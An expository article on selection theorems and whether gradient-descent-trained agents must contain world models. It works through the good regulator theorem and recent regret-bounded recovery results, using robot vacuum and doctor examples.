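# How far selection theorems constrain what gradient descent produces

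## What selection theorems claim, and what gradient descent does

A selection theorem is a mathematical result showing that any system that performs a given set of tasks well enough must have a particular structure. That structure is often a world model, meaning an approximation of how an environment's next state depends on its present state and on the action an agent takes. If good performance guaranteed such structure in neural networks, researchers could use test scores, which are easy to measure, as evidence about a network's internal structure, which is hard to inspect. But the best-known theorems describe ideal performers. Engineers train networks on limited data by gradient descent, a long series of small corrections, and stop while the network still makes mistakes. Researchers dispute how much the theorems imply about such networks.

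The term "selection theorem" comes from John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021), a research proposal on the forum LessWrong. A selection theorem "tells us something about what agent type signatures will be selected ..." across a wide range of environments. An agent's type signature describes its main components (such as a goal or a world model), what passes between them, and how they correspond to the underlying physical or computational parts. Wentworth's examples of selection are natural selection, in which unfit organisms die out; economic profitability, in which unprofitable traders go bankrupt; and machine-learning training, which moves a network away from parameter values that score badly. An introductory essay, *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), adds the example of a researcher who keeps some prototypes and scraps others.

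A selection theorem need not mention any of these processes. Wentworth also counts proofs that every optimum has some property, or that any strategy without the property does worse than some strategy with it. The expectation that the worse strategy will not survive is separate from the proof and holds only if all else is equal.

Coherence theorems, which concern agents that choose among bets, are a standard example. If no other strategy would serve an agent at least as well in every case and better in some, the agent acts as though it maximised expected utility. That is, it chooses as though it gave each outcome a probability and a value, then picked the bet with the highest average value. Wentworth describes this as behavioural equivalence. The agent makes the same choices as an expected utility maximiser, but it need not represent probabilities or values internally.

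Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the mathematics of agency, raised the underlying question in 2019: does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like architecture? Behaviour here is the input-output map that a system computes, and architecture concerns the mechanism, the internal steps by which the system computes it. (Someone who adds 12 thirteen times and someone who does long multiplication both get 156, but by different mechanisms.) One candidate for an agent-like architecture is a system that has a goal and a world model, and searches for an output that the model predicts will lead to the goal. Garrabrant did not think the question was well specified, and mostly expected the answer to be no. In the version Garrabrant hoped someone might prove, the agent-like architecture may lie in the history that produced a program instead of in the program itself, so a giant lookup table is not an immediate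 counterexample. *Understanding Selection Theorems* still listed the question as open three years later.

### The good regulator theorem

A much older result is the simplest case of a theorem that proves less than its slogan suggests. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to a system's state so as to make the outcome as predictable as possible. They expressed this as minimising the outcome's entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over the possible results. They proved that the simplest regulator that minimises entropy always gives the same response to the same state, and they counted the rule linking states to responses as a model of the system.

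The proof starts with a regulator that, in some state, picks at random between two actions that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall makes the distribution of outcomes less even, which lowers its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore randomise only among actions with the same outcome. That randomness serves no purpose, and removing it leaves one action per state. The proof does not address how the regulator arrives at its action.

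The flaw is that a rule mapping states to responses can be constant. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator holds the putter at the same angle every time, such as 63 degrees. It is optimal, and its angle is trivially a function of where the hole is, but it models nothing. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) raises the same objection. A regulator can also succeed in the theorem's sense without being useful. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a thermostat that reliably brings a room to 350°F. The "every" in the title of Conant and Ashby's paper is also too strong, because they allowed that some optimal regulators are not models, and set those aside as unnecessarily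 complex.

Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) points out that the 1970 proof shows only that a good regulator is equivalent to one that first reconstructs the system's state and then acts on the reconstruction. It does not show that the regulator itself reconstructs anything. The post then looks for conditions that would force it to. In its setup, the regulator receives information in two batches and must carry what it needs from the first in as small a memory as possible. The second batch determines which of many tasks it faces. If the tasks are so varied that any difference in what the first batch implies about the system matters for at least one of them, an optimal regulator's memory must hold exactly the probabilities that the first batch justifies. This argument depends mainly on the variety of tasks. Newer theorems, such as those of Richens and colleagues and of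 *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), also rely on a range of tasks, but assume a bound on regret instead of strict optimality.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repair the theorem in another way. They prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates consistently as sensor readings come in. The theorem needs almost no assumptions, so it applies even to a doorstop, which an observer can interpret as having a single unchanging belief, that things are in a state from which they will stay in order.

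### Training by gradient descent

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. For each parameter, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. According to the textbook chapter *Landscapes and Gradient Descent* in Dive into Deep Learning, all standard deep learning optimisers repeatedly evaluate the gradient and then step in the opposite direction.

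The same textbook illustrates this with one parameter, x, in an example that the study site 1Cademy reproduces. The loss is x², so the best value of x is 0 and the gradient is 2x. x starts at 10, and each step subtracts 0.05 times the gradient. The first gradient is 20, so x falls by 1, to 9. The next is 18, so x falls to 8.1. Each step reduces x by a tenth, so after ten steps x is about 3.49 and the loss has dropped from 100 to about 12. More steps would bring x arbitrarily close to 0 but never exactly to 0. In practice, people stop when the budget runs out or the result is good enough.

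A real network's loss is usually an average over its training examples, but the people who rely on the network care about how it handles inputs it was not trained on. The training distribution is the range of inputs and tasks in training and how often each occurs. If a robot vacuum cleaner is trained in a thousand single-storey flats and two houses with stairs, its mistakes near stairs barely raise the loss, so gradient descent does little to correct them.

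Real networks also have many parameters, and many different settings can fit the data equally well. With two parameters and the loss (a + b − 10)², for example, every pair that adds up to 10 is perfect. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent changes both parameters at the same rate and ends near (5, 5). Starting from (4, 0), it ends near (7, 3). Neither start leads to (10, 0), though that pair is just as good. Inductive bias is whatever leads training to one solution rather than others that fit the training data equally well, and in this example it comes from the starting point and the step rule. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) considers a different bias, towards low-complexity solutions, as one factor in whether a network learns a world model.

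In theorems about agents, a policy is the map from what an agent has seen, and the goal it has, to what it does next. Regret is how far the agent falls short of the best achievable performance. Richens and colleagues measure this shortfall as a fraction of the best achievable performance. If the best possible vacuum cleaner would complete an errand 80 per cent of the time and the actual one completes it 72 per cent of the time, the shortfall is a tenth. An errand that no machine could complete does not count against the agent.

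### Recoverable, decodable and used models

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* notes that the term "world model" still has no precise definition. The claim that a network contains one can mean at least three things. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) illustrate their own definition with a robot vacuum cleaner whose network takes in camera images and drives the motors. The same example can illustrate all three meanings.

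Suppose an observer may not open the machine but can give it a long series of choices between two errands, such as reaching the kitchen across the rug or reaching the hall by the ramp, and record which one it attempts. A competent machine tends to attempt the errand more likely to succeed, so its choices carry information about how often the wheels slip on the rug and where each movement leads. With enough well-chosen errands, the observer can calculate those probabilities. The machine then contains a recoverable model, meaning one that somebody can compute from the machine's choices. Richens and colleagues prove a result of this sort. They add that it shows the policy encodes a model, but not that the machine uses that model for planning or anything else.

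Researchers can also look inside the machine. While the network runs, its units produce numbers called activations. A researcher can train a probe, a small model that reads some quantity from the activations, in this case the machine's position on the floor plan. If the probe succeeds, the position is decodable. Li and colleagues require the probe to be simple, and they require that a comparably simple probe fail on the raw camera image, since otherwise the success would be due to the probe or the data. Even if the position is decodable by this standard, the machine may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the position may be left over from earlier processing and that later computation may never draw on it.

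To test whether the network uses the model, the researcher can overwrite the activations that encode the machine's position so that they indicate the kitchen while the machine is in the hall. If the machine then turns as it would in the kitchen, the network uses the model.

The information a probe can decode from a real network is not always the information the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image-processing networks that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the parts of the representation that belong to the objects, but swapping those parts for others no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the swap changed the answer, although probes recovered little of the count there. Simple probes may likewise fail to find a recoverable model, because recovering it may require combining the network's answers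 to many tasks that it never handles at once.

These literatures also use the word "model" differently. For Li and colleagues, a representation of the present state is enough, whereas Richens and colleagues mean a predictor of what each action will lead to. Finding a representation of the present state does not establish that the network also has the rules for how that state changes.

### From a theorem to a trained network

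Suppose someone proves that any vacuum cleaner that performs perfectly in every home must contain an accurate model of the home it is in. We would need four further steps to conclude anything about the vacuum cleaner in the shop.

1. Approximate competence must be enough. The machine in the shop gets stuck now and then, so the theorem has to hold for performers that fall short of the best, perhaps with a less accurate model as its conclusion.
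2. Training must cover the tasks the theorem assumes. A proof about performance in every home does not apply to a machine that practised only in single-storey flats, unless its competence happens to extend to the rest.
3. The conclusion must concern mechanism and not only behaviour. A recoverable model is a fact about the machine's choices. A claim about how it arrives at them needs a model that the network uses.
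4. Gradient descent must find the solutions the theorem describes. If the theorem covers every system that performs well enough, training need only reach that performance. If it covers only the simplest such systems, or those with the smallest memory, as the regulator results do, training must also favour those.

Anyone who hopes to steer a network by editing its internal map needs the step about mechanism, but someone who only wants to know what information the network must hold can skip it.

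## Proofs about imperfect agents in fully observed environments

Several theorems assume that an agent's regret is at most δ, rather than that it performs perfectly, and bound the error in a model recovered from the agent's choices. A smaller δ should mean a better model, but the theorems differ in how much better and in which tasks the agent must be competent at.

### Agents that cope with changes to their environment

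*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that makes a single decision and has to keep making it well when its environment changes. The paper describes the environment with a causal model, which consists of a set of variables, arrows showing which variables directly affect which, and the probabilities of each variable's values given the variables that directly affect it. A causal model contains more information than correlations alone. Infections and fevers would be correlated whether infections caused fevers or fevers caused infections, but a causal model includes the direction. If the arrow runs from infection to fever, the model predicts that curing the infection will bring down the fever, but that bringing down the fever will not cure the infection.

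A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, for example by fixing it, adding a constant to it, or swapping true and false. A mixture of local interventions applies one of several at random, with set probabilities. The theorem assumes that the agent's regret, here the loss in expected utility compared with the best policy, is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables. This is a strong assumption, and nothing guarantees that real training involves so many kinds of change. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which mixture is in force. This doesn't make the theorem less general, because an agent that stays within the regret bound without that information could do the same with it by ignoring it.

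Richens and Everitt's example of a doctor who prescribes painkillers shows how choices can reveal a causal model. Patients may have disease X, disease Y, both or neither. Nobody can observe the diseases directly, but each has a treatment. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that giving a painkiller to a patient without X is worth 3 units if the patient has Y and −1 if not. An observer who knows these values wants to find p, the probability that a patient has Y after the treatment for X. Prescribing the painkiller to these patients is worth 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 on average.

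Now suppose that a fraction q of the patients get the treatment for X alone and the rest get both treatments. The doctor knows q but not who got what. Patients who had both treatments do not have Y, so prescribing to them is worth −1. Over the whole group, prescribing is worth q(4p − 1) − (1 − q), which simplifies to 4pq − 1. A perfect doctor therefore prescribes when q is above 1/(4p) and withholds when it is below. If the observer varies q and sees the doctor switch at q = 0.5, then p must be 0.5. (If p is below a quarter, the doctor never prescribes, and the observer has to mix in an intervention that gives everyone Y instead.)

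The observer can repeat the exercise with X present in every patient. If the probability of Y differs, X affects Y. The general proof starts at the utility and works backwards along the arrows, using the probabilities already found to isolate the next one. For a perfect agent, the method recovers every arrow and probability among the variables that influence the utility, including variables the agent never observes.

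The theorem excludes tasks where one decision is best whatever happens, because the agent's choices then reveal nothing. It also holds only for "almost all" environments. In an exception, one variable might change how widely another varies but not its average. If the utility depends only on that average, no decision will reflect the first variable. Such exceptions require exact coincidences among the probabilities, so an environment drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one.

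If the doctor is imperfect, with regret as high as 0.1 units, the switch can come anywhere that 4pq − 1 lies between −0.1 and 0.1. When p is 0.5, the switch comes between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55, so the observer's estimate of p falls between about 0.45 and 0.56. Halving the regret roughly halves the error. Theorem 2 of Richens and Everitt's paper proves in general that, when the bound δ on regret is small, the largest possible error in each of the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ.

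Errors in the estimated probabilities also limit which arrows the method can recover. If curing X lowers the probability of Y only from 0.52 to 0.50, errors of 0.05 will hide the difference. The method draws an arrow only when the difference is too large for the errors to explain, so the recovered graph contains no false arrows but may lack some true ones. The missing arrows represent weak effects, about the size of δ. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse: an agent with an approximately correct causal model can achieve low regret under all these changes, and its regret grows in proportion to the model's error.

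The researchers tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables joined by an arrow. Their simulated agent chose at random whenever the worse decision was still within the regret bound. Even when that bound was 30 per cent of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method got the direction of the arrow right in about 90 per cent of environments, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is encouraging about the method's tolerance for error, but the environments were about as small as they could be, and the researchers simulated the agents by calculating the best decision and adding mistakes, rather than by training networks.

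The observer must also know the utility function and the list of variables. The theorem covers only tasks in which the decision does not change the parts of the environment that affect the utility, which includes labelling an image but not steering a robot. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to the excluded tasks, since the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs.

### Agents that pursue many goals

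The theorem that Richens and colleagues proved a year later does cover agents whose actions change their environment. It keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent always sees the current state, that the transition probabilities don't change over time, and that every state can be reached from every other. A goal is a series of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest series. The theorem also assumes that for every goal of depth up to n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

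An observer recovers the transition probabilities, meaning the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner's wheels slip 30 per cent of the time when it drives onto the rug. The observer does not know this figure and cannot watch the machine drive, but can set it a goal with two branches: either beep, then drive onto the rug N times and slip at most k times, or flash a light, then drive onto the rug N times and slip more than k times. The observer needs to see only the machine's first action, which commits it to one branch.

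The machine cannot influence how often it slips. It must return to the rug after each attempt, but a competent machine always gets there eventually, because every place is reachable from every other and there is no deadline. Its chance of success therefore depends only on which branch it picked and on the slip probability. In ten attempts, the chance of at most two slips is 38 per cent and the chance of at most three is 65 per cent, so a perfect machine flashes when k is 0, 1 or 2 and beeps when k is 3 or more. The observer raises k from zero, sees the machine switch at 3, and estimates the slip probability as 3/10. In general, a perfect machine switches at the median number of slips, which is always within one of the average number.

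An imperfect machine may pick the less likely branch only if that branch's chance is at least 1 − δ times the other's. With δ = 0.1, the machine in the example must still switch at 3. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the observer's estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. More attempts narrow the range, because the typical variation in the number of slips grows only with the square root of N and so shrinks as a fraction of N. With 100 attempts, the machine with δ = 0.5 must switch between 28 and 32, and the estimate is off by at most 0.02.

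Although the theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, the proof needs only goals of this one kind. It uses one goal for each combination of a transition and a value of k. *What Capable Agents Must Know* puts the total on the order of n times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. That is far fewer than all possible goals, but these goals are peculiar, and few engineers would think to train a machine on them.

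The recovered probabilities contain less information than the causal model of the 2024 theorem. If the state consists of two quantities that change together at each step, the transition probabilities can be the same whichever one causes the other to change. An agent can plan perfectly for every goal without knowing which is the cause, but it would need to know this to cope with someone tampering with one of the quantities. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

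### How accurate the model has to be

Each attempt uses two sub-goals (drive onto the rug, then slip or not) and the opening signal uses one, so N attempts need a goal depth of 2N + 1. If P is the true transition probability, Theorem 1 of the 2025 paper limits the error in its estimate to at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an agent with δ = 0.1, this gives the following limits.

| Goal depth n | P = 0.5 | P = 0.1 | P = 0.01 |
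|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.064 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.0047 |
| 10,000 | 0.0075 | 0.0045 | 0.0015 |

At depth 50, the error limit is already useful for events with an even chance, but much less so for rare ones. For an event with a true probability of 0.01, the limit is 0.02, so the probability in the recovered model could be anywhere from zero to 0.03. Guaranteeing an error of no more than a tenth of the true probability would require an agent that is competent at goals some 22,000 steps deep. The theorem therefore allows a competent agent to know little about rare events that matter greatly to its owner, such as a robot falling down the stairs.

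Depth matters more than reliability in this formula. For a transition with an even chance of occurring, the error limit is 0.07 for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.9) on every goal up to depth 1,000. The limit is 0.11 for an agent that succeeds 90 per cent as often as the best on goals up to depth 50. At n = 1 the formula divides by zero and sets no limit.

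Surprisingly, making the agent perfect barely tightens the error bound. At depth 50, reducing δ from 0.1 to 0 only lowers the bound for a probability of 0.5 from 0.106 to 0.101. But the same theorem also states that the error scales as δ/√n + 1/n when δ is small and n is large, which would make a perfect agent's error fall as 1/n, much faster than the bound does.

The appendix resolves this by deriving the two results separately. The general formula comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability any distribution can have far from its average. The formula places the switching point within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the average count. For a perfect agent (δ = 0), that is one standard deviation, which is a very loose bound because the median is within one count of the average.

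The faster rate comes from the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits how far the distribution of successes can differ from a bell curve. The resulting approximation is more precise, but it needs δ to be small and N × P(1 − P) to be large. For an event with an even chance, at depth 1,000 and δ = 0.1, it gives an error of about 0.007, compared with 0.024 from the general formula. For a one-in-a-hundred event at the same depth, N × P(1 − P) is only about 5, so the general formula is safer. The two results do not conflict, because both are upper limits on the error.

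### Recovering models from agents that sometimes fail completely

Both results need a bound on the agent's worst-case regret. If an agent does reasonably well at almost every goal but always fails at one, its worst-case regret is 1, and the general formula sets no limit. Real agents are often like this, so Richens and colleagues ran an experiment to see how much the assumption matters.

The researchers generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. Their agents learned about it from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each duration. The researchers then recovered a model from each agent using simpler goals than those in the proof. These goals offered a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures, such as slipping in all of five attempts or in none of twelve.

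The agents failed some goals completely at every goal depth and for every amount of training, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate on average. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the mean error in a transition probability was 0.066 when the researchers used goals up to depth 10, and 0.031 with goals up to depth 200. Across agents, the mean error fell roughly as n to the power −1/2, as in the general formula. Here n was the greatest depth at which an agent's average regret was at most 0.04, so it measured the agent's competence, not the depth of the questions.

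Asking deeper questions alone soon stopped reducing the error. For agents with 500 steps of experience, it fell from 0.171 at depth 10 to 0.157 at depth 50, then barely changed through depth 600. The likely reason is that each agent planned with a model of the environment estimated from its own exploration, and deeper questions recovered that model more exactly, including its mistakes. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, and estimating a probability near 0.2 from 100 trials gives a typical error of about 0.03. The researchers found about that error for agents with 10,000 steps, which fits this explanation and suggests that the recovery itself added very little error.

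This also limits what we can infer from the experiment about trained networks. The recovery algorithm used only the agents' choices, so the experiment fairly tested whether an observer can extract a model from an agent that breaks the theorem's assumption. But every agent was built with a model, so the experiment did not test whether a network without a built-in model would acquire one in training.

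### Agents that choose at random

The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action given the same situation and goal. Many trained agents instead assign each action a probability and choose one at random according to those probabilities. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this assumption and also covers environments that the agent can only partly observe.

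An agent that randomises can flip a coin between "at most k" and "more than k". Its probability of success is then the average of the two branches' probabilities, which is at least half that of the better branch. Its regret is therefore at most one half, even though its choices reveal nothing about the environment. This is why Cifuentes's theorem requires δ to be below one half, whereas the deterministic theorem holds for any δ below 1.

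Below that threshold, an agent must favour the better branch whenever the two chances are far enough apart. The observer looks for the value of k at which the agent's preference tips from one branch to the other. For N attempts, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

The error still shrinks as one over the square root of N, but the constants are worse, and L grows without bound as δ approaches one half. With δ = 0.1 and an even chance, the limit on the error at a depth of about 1,000 is 0.032, against 0.024 for a deterministic agent. At a depth of about 50, it is 0.19 instead of 0.11. Cifuentes finds the weaker limit unsurprising, because a randomising agent can partly make up for not knowing which option is better by mixing the two.

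### Fewer and simpler goals

Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals at which the agent has to be competent. In the theorem's formal language, "at most k slips in 25 attempts" is a list of every acceptable sequence of slips and non-slips, and the goal's two branches together list all 33 million possible sequences. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two sequences are enough for deterministic agents. These goals are much like the ones in the 2025 experiment, a run of successes against a run of failures.

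A perfect machine's choices between bets reveal the approximate slip probability. If that probability is 0.3, the machine would rather bet on three attempts in a row without a slip (34 per cent) than on a slip in one attempt (30 per cent), and would rather bet on a slip in one attempt than on four in a row without one (24 per cent). These two preferences put the slip probability between 0.276 and 0.318. If the machine also prefers betting on 33 attempts in a row without a slip to betting on ten slips in a row, and prefers ten slips in a row to 34 attempts without one, the range narrows to between 0.299 and 0.303.

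The error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the general formula of 2025. The proof again requires δ to be below one half, though Cifuentes thinks a more complicated argument would remove the restriction. The number of goals with two sequences grows exponentially with depth, while the total number of goals grows doubly exponentially. For each transition, the proof uses only a number of goals proportional to n.

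However, ten slips in a row will happen only about six times in a million, and 33 attempts in a row without a slip hardly more often. Regret is a fraction of the best achievable performance, so the theorem still requires the machine to choose well between two outcomes that it will almost never achieve. In the "at most k or more than k" goals, by contrast, the better branch always has at least an even chance. A training process that rewards success would give a network almost no feedback on the long runs, so although the set of goals is smaller, the network is less likely to become good at them by practising.

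### From the worst case to the average

*What Capable Agents Must Know* weakens the assumption in a way that matters more for trained networks, because training lowers the average loss without guaranteeing anything about the worst case. The paper's first theorem requires only that regret be low on average over the "at most k or more than k" goals, with every transition and every k weighted equally. It also allows the agent to choose at random.

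The proof treats each goal as a bet. If one branch succeeds with probability u and the other with probability 1 − u, the decision margin m is the distance between u and one half. It measures how clear the right bet is. Let w be the probability that the agent makes the wrong bet. The paper's Lemma 1 shows that the regret is then exactly

w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

If the chances are 75 and 25 per cent, m is 0.25 and regret is two thirds of w, so an agent with a regret of 0.1 makes the wrong bet 15 per cent of the time. If the chances are 55 and 45 per cent, an agent that always bets wrong has a regret of only 0.18. Low regret is therefore strong evidence of how an agent bets when the chances are far apart, but very weak evidence when they are close.

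The theorem handles this by choosing a cut-off margin, γ. For a given transition, only values of k near the median have margins below γ, and their share of all values shrinks as the number of attempts N grows. On the rest, the lemma limits how often the agent can be wrong. The observer adds up the agent's probabilities of betting on "more than k" over all values of k, and this sum approximates the median. Averaged over all transitions, the error in the recovered probabilities is at most

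√( (1 + 2γ) / (1 − 2γ) ) / √N + (average regret) × (1 + 2γ) / (4γ),

plus a term that shrinks as 1/N.

Only part of this limit improves with depth. The part that depends on regret does not contain N, and no choice of γ can bring it below the average regret. With an average regret of 0.1 and 500 attempts, the best choice of γ gives a limit of about 0.22. The worst-case theorem gives 0.024 for a transition with probability 0.5, with about the same number of attempts and δ = 0.1. The new limit also applies only to the average over transitions, so an agent can be badly wrong about some of them.

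An agent can have an average regret below 0.1 on these goals while knowing nothing about its environment. Suppose an agent in an environment with 20 states always bets on "at most k", whatever the goal. When it has to reach a particular state, it wanders at random until it gets there, which adds no regret because there is no deadline. The probabilities of an action's 20 possible next states add up to 1, so they average 0.05. For a next state with probability P, the bet on "at most k" is wrong only when k is below about N × P, which is a fraction P of the possible values. The agent's average regret is therefore about 0.05. An observer would recover a model from this agent that gives every transition a probability of zero, and that model's average error is also 0.05.

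With 1,000 states, the same agent's average regret would be about 0.001. On this family of goals, average regret is therefore evidence of a world model only if it is well below one divided by the number of states. The paper rules out such lopsided tests in its theorems about hidden states, but not in this theorem. The agent would fail a worst-case bound, because its regret is close to 1 on a near-certain transition with a low k.

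## What the proofs leave undetermined

Some questions about an environment stay open even when the agent is perfect, because its best choices are the same whatever the answer.

### Goals that end after one step

Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem, about agents whose goals all end after one step. Each goal is a set of states, and the agent succeeds if its first action takes it into that set. A perfect agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. If the vacuum cleaner gets to the hall by the ramp rather than the rug, the ramp might work 90 per cent of the time and the rug 60 per cent, or the chances might be 2 per cent and 1 per cent.

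The proof considers an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is optimal there, so an observer can never rule that environment out. Any single transition in it can have any probability, so the observer learns only that each probability lies between 0 and 1. Knowing that the actions do differ would hardly help. If an action has its real effect one time in a thousand, and the next state otherwise comes from a fixed distribution that ignores the action, the best action for every goal stays the same, but the transition probabilities can be almost anything.

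The agent's choices still provide some evidence. Suppose an observer initially considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely for the ramp, and likewise for the rug. If the agent then prefers the ramp, the observer's expected success rate for the ramp rises from a half to two thirds. The theorem shows only that such evidence can't set a firm limit on the success rate.

Deeper goals do reveal the transition probabilities, but even the exact probabilities do not generally determine what would have happened under a different action. Suppose the machine gets stuck half the time, whichever side of the table it passes. A box might stand on one side or the other at random on each trip, so a machine that got stuck on the left would have got through on the right. Or a worn wheel might jam on half of all trips, so the machine would have got stuck on either side. The transition probabilities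 are the same in both cases, so an agent can be perfect at every goal without knowing whether the machine would have got through on the other side. *What Capable Agents Must Know* uses a pair of environments like these to prove that the probabilities are not enough.

### Hidden states

A real vacuum cleaner sees only part of its environment's state. Its camera may show the same stretch of corridor whether the kitchen door behind it is open or shut, so what it should do next depends on what it saw earlier. For such cases, *What Capable Agents Must Know* uses bets on tests. A test specifies a series of actions and an event in the observations that follow, such as seeing kitchen tiles after turning round and driving two metres. The agent bets for or against the event before the actions take place.

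Different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations, so the paper studies the probability of each test's event given the agent's history, rather than the transition probabilities of the hidden states. An agent could calculate all of these event probabilities from its belief state, which consists of the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states after that history.

The paper's Theorem 2 limits how often the agent bets wrongly on clear tests, those with a decision margin of at least γ. The probability that a test is clear and the agent bets wrongly on it is at most the average regret times (1 + 2γ)/(4γ). With γ = 0.25 and an average regret of 0.05, this limit is 0.075. Dividing it by the share of tests that are clear gives the limit on the agent's error rate on those tests. If half of all tests are clear, that rate is at most 15 per cent. If only a tenth are,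 the limit is 75 per cent, which barely constrains the agent.

Even an agent that flips a coin on every test can meet this last bound. Suppose nine tenths of the tests have exactly even chances, so that neither bet is wrong. The coin-flipper's regret is zero on these and at most one half on the rest, so its average regret is at most 0.05. The paper assumes that some clear tests favour each side, so that an agent that always makes the same bet must lose some of them. But the remaining tenth would satisfy that assumption if half of its tests clearly favoured each side, and the coin-flipper would still meet the bound.

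Proposition 1 of the paper shows that an observer may be unable to work out probabilities from an agent's bets, even when the agent is perfect. In an example equivalent to the paper's, a lamp is about to turn green or red, and will then stay that colour whatever the agent does. Every test amounts to backing green, red, both or neither. A perfect agent backs the more likely colour, so it makes the same bets whether the probability of green is 80 or 99 per cent, and an observer can't tell from them which it is. In the fully observed proofs, the observer had the agent repeat an attempt many times and bet on the count, but that method doesn't work here because the lamp changes only once.

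Theorem 3 avoids this problem by having the agent choose between betting on green and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers green to an 85 per cent ticket but prefers a 95 per cent ticket to green, the observer can place green's probability between 85 and 95 per cent. With K evenly spaced tickets, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²).

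With ten tickets and an average regret of 0.05, the typical (root-mean-square) error could be as high as 0.32. Guessing one half every time would do better, with an error of 0.29, if the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. To guarantee an error of no more than 0.1, the agent's average regret must be below 0.005, however many tickets the observer uses.

Theorem 4 goes further and recovers the rules by which predictions change after each action and observation. It assumes that these rules are linear and that the observer can query the agent after suitably chosen histories. Suppose there are five basic tests, five actions and ten possible observations, and each chosen history makes one test certain to succeed and the others certain to fail. The theorem's condition then requires average regret below about 0.0001. Cifuentes also recovers a model from agents that see only part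 of the state, but *What Capable Agents Must Know* points out that this result is for goals that are themselves fully observed.

### What an agent must remember

Theorem 5 is about the agent's memory, so it comes closer to a claim about what is inside the agent. Suppose the vacuum cleaner passes the kitchen door and stores nothing about it. If the door was open, the right bet is "yes, it can reach the kitchen", and if the door was shut, the right bet is "no". In each case, the right bet has at least a 75 per cent chance of winning. The vacuum cleaner's memory is the same in both cases, so it must bet "yes" with the same probability, x, in both. It is then wrong with probability 1 − x when the door was open and x when it was shut, which averages one half. By the formula for regret, its average regret over the two cases is at least a third.

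Aliasing occurs when an agent's memory treats two histories as the same although they require different predictions. The theorem considers pairs of histories that end in the same observation, combined with randomly chosen tests. At a margin of 0.25, average regret is at least a third of the share of these combinations in which the memory treats the two histories as the same and the test reveals the error. An agent with an average regret of 0.05 can therefore make such an error in at most 15 per cent of combinations.

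How much the agent must remember depends on the tests. If only one test in ten involves the door, an agent that always forgets the door can have an average regret as low as 0.033. The theorem also defines memory broadly, as any summary of the history that determines the agent's bets. A complete recording of everything the agent has seen would qualify, and it would differ for any two different histories.

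### How much a single reward function reveals

The theorems so far require an agent that can pursue many goals, but reinforcement learning often trains an agent to maximise a single reward. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) works out how much an observer can learn about the environment from a policy that is optimal for one reward function. The agent sees the whole state and always takes the same action in a given state. The reward depends only on the state and varies between states. The observer initially treats all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely.

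Learning which policy is optimal gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. (One bit halves the possibilities.) The agent picks one of m actions in each of n states, so there are mⁿ possible policies. Almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy, since ties require exact coincidences. Swapping the effects of two actions in some state turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an environment where another is. Such swaps can turn any policy into any other, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Learning which one is optimal therefore cuts the number of possible environments by a factor of mⁿ.

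A deterministic policy for an environment with 20 states and 5 actions carries at most about 46 bits. A full model of the same environment has 1,900 free parameters, so the policy supplies about one fortieth of a bit for each. Policies for several reward functions would reveal more, but each can add at most 46 bits, so an observer would need at least 41 policies to average one bit per parameter.

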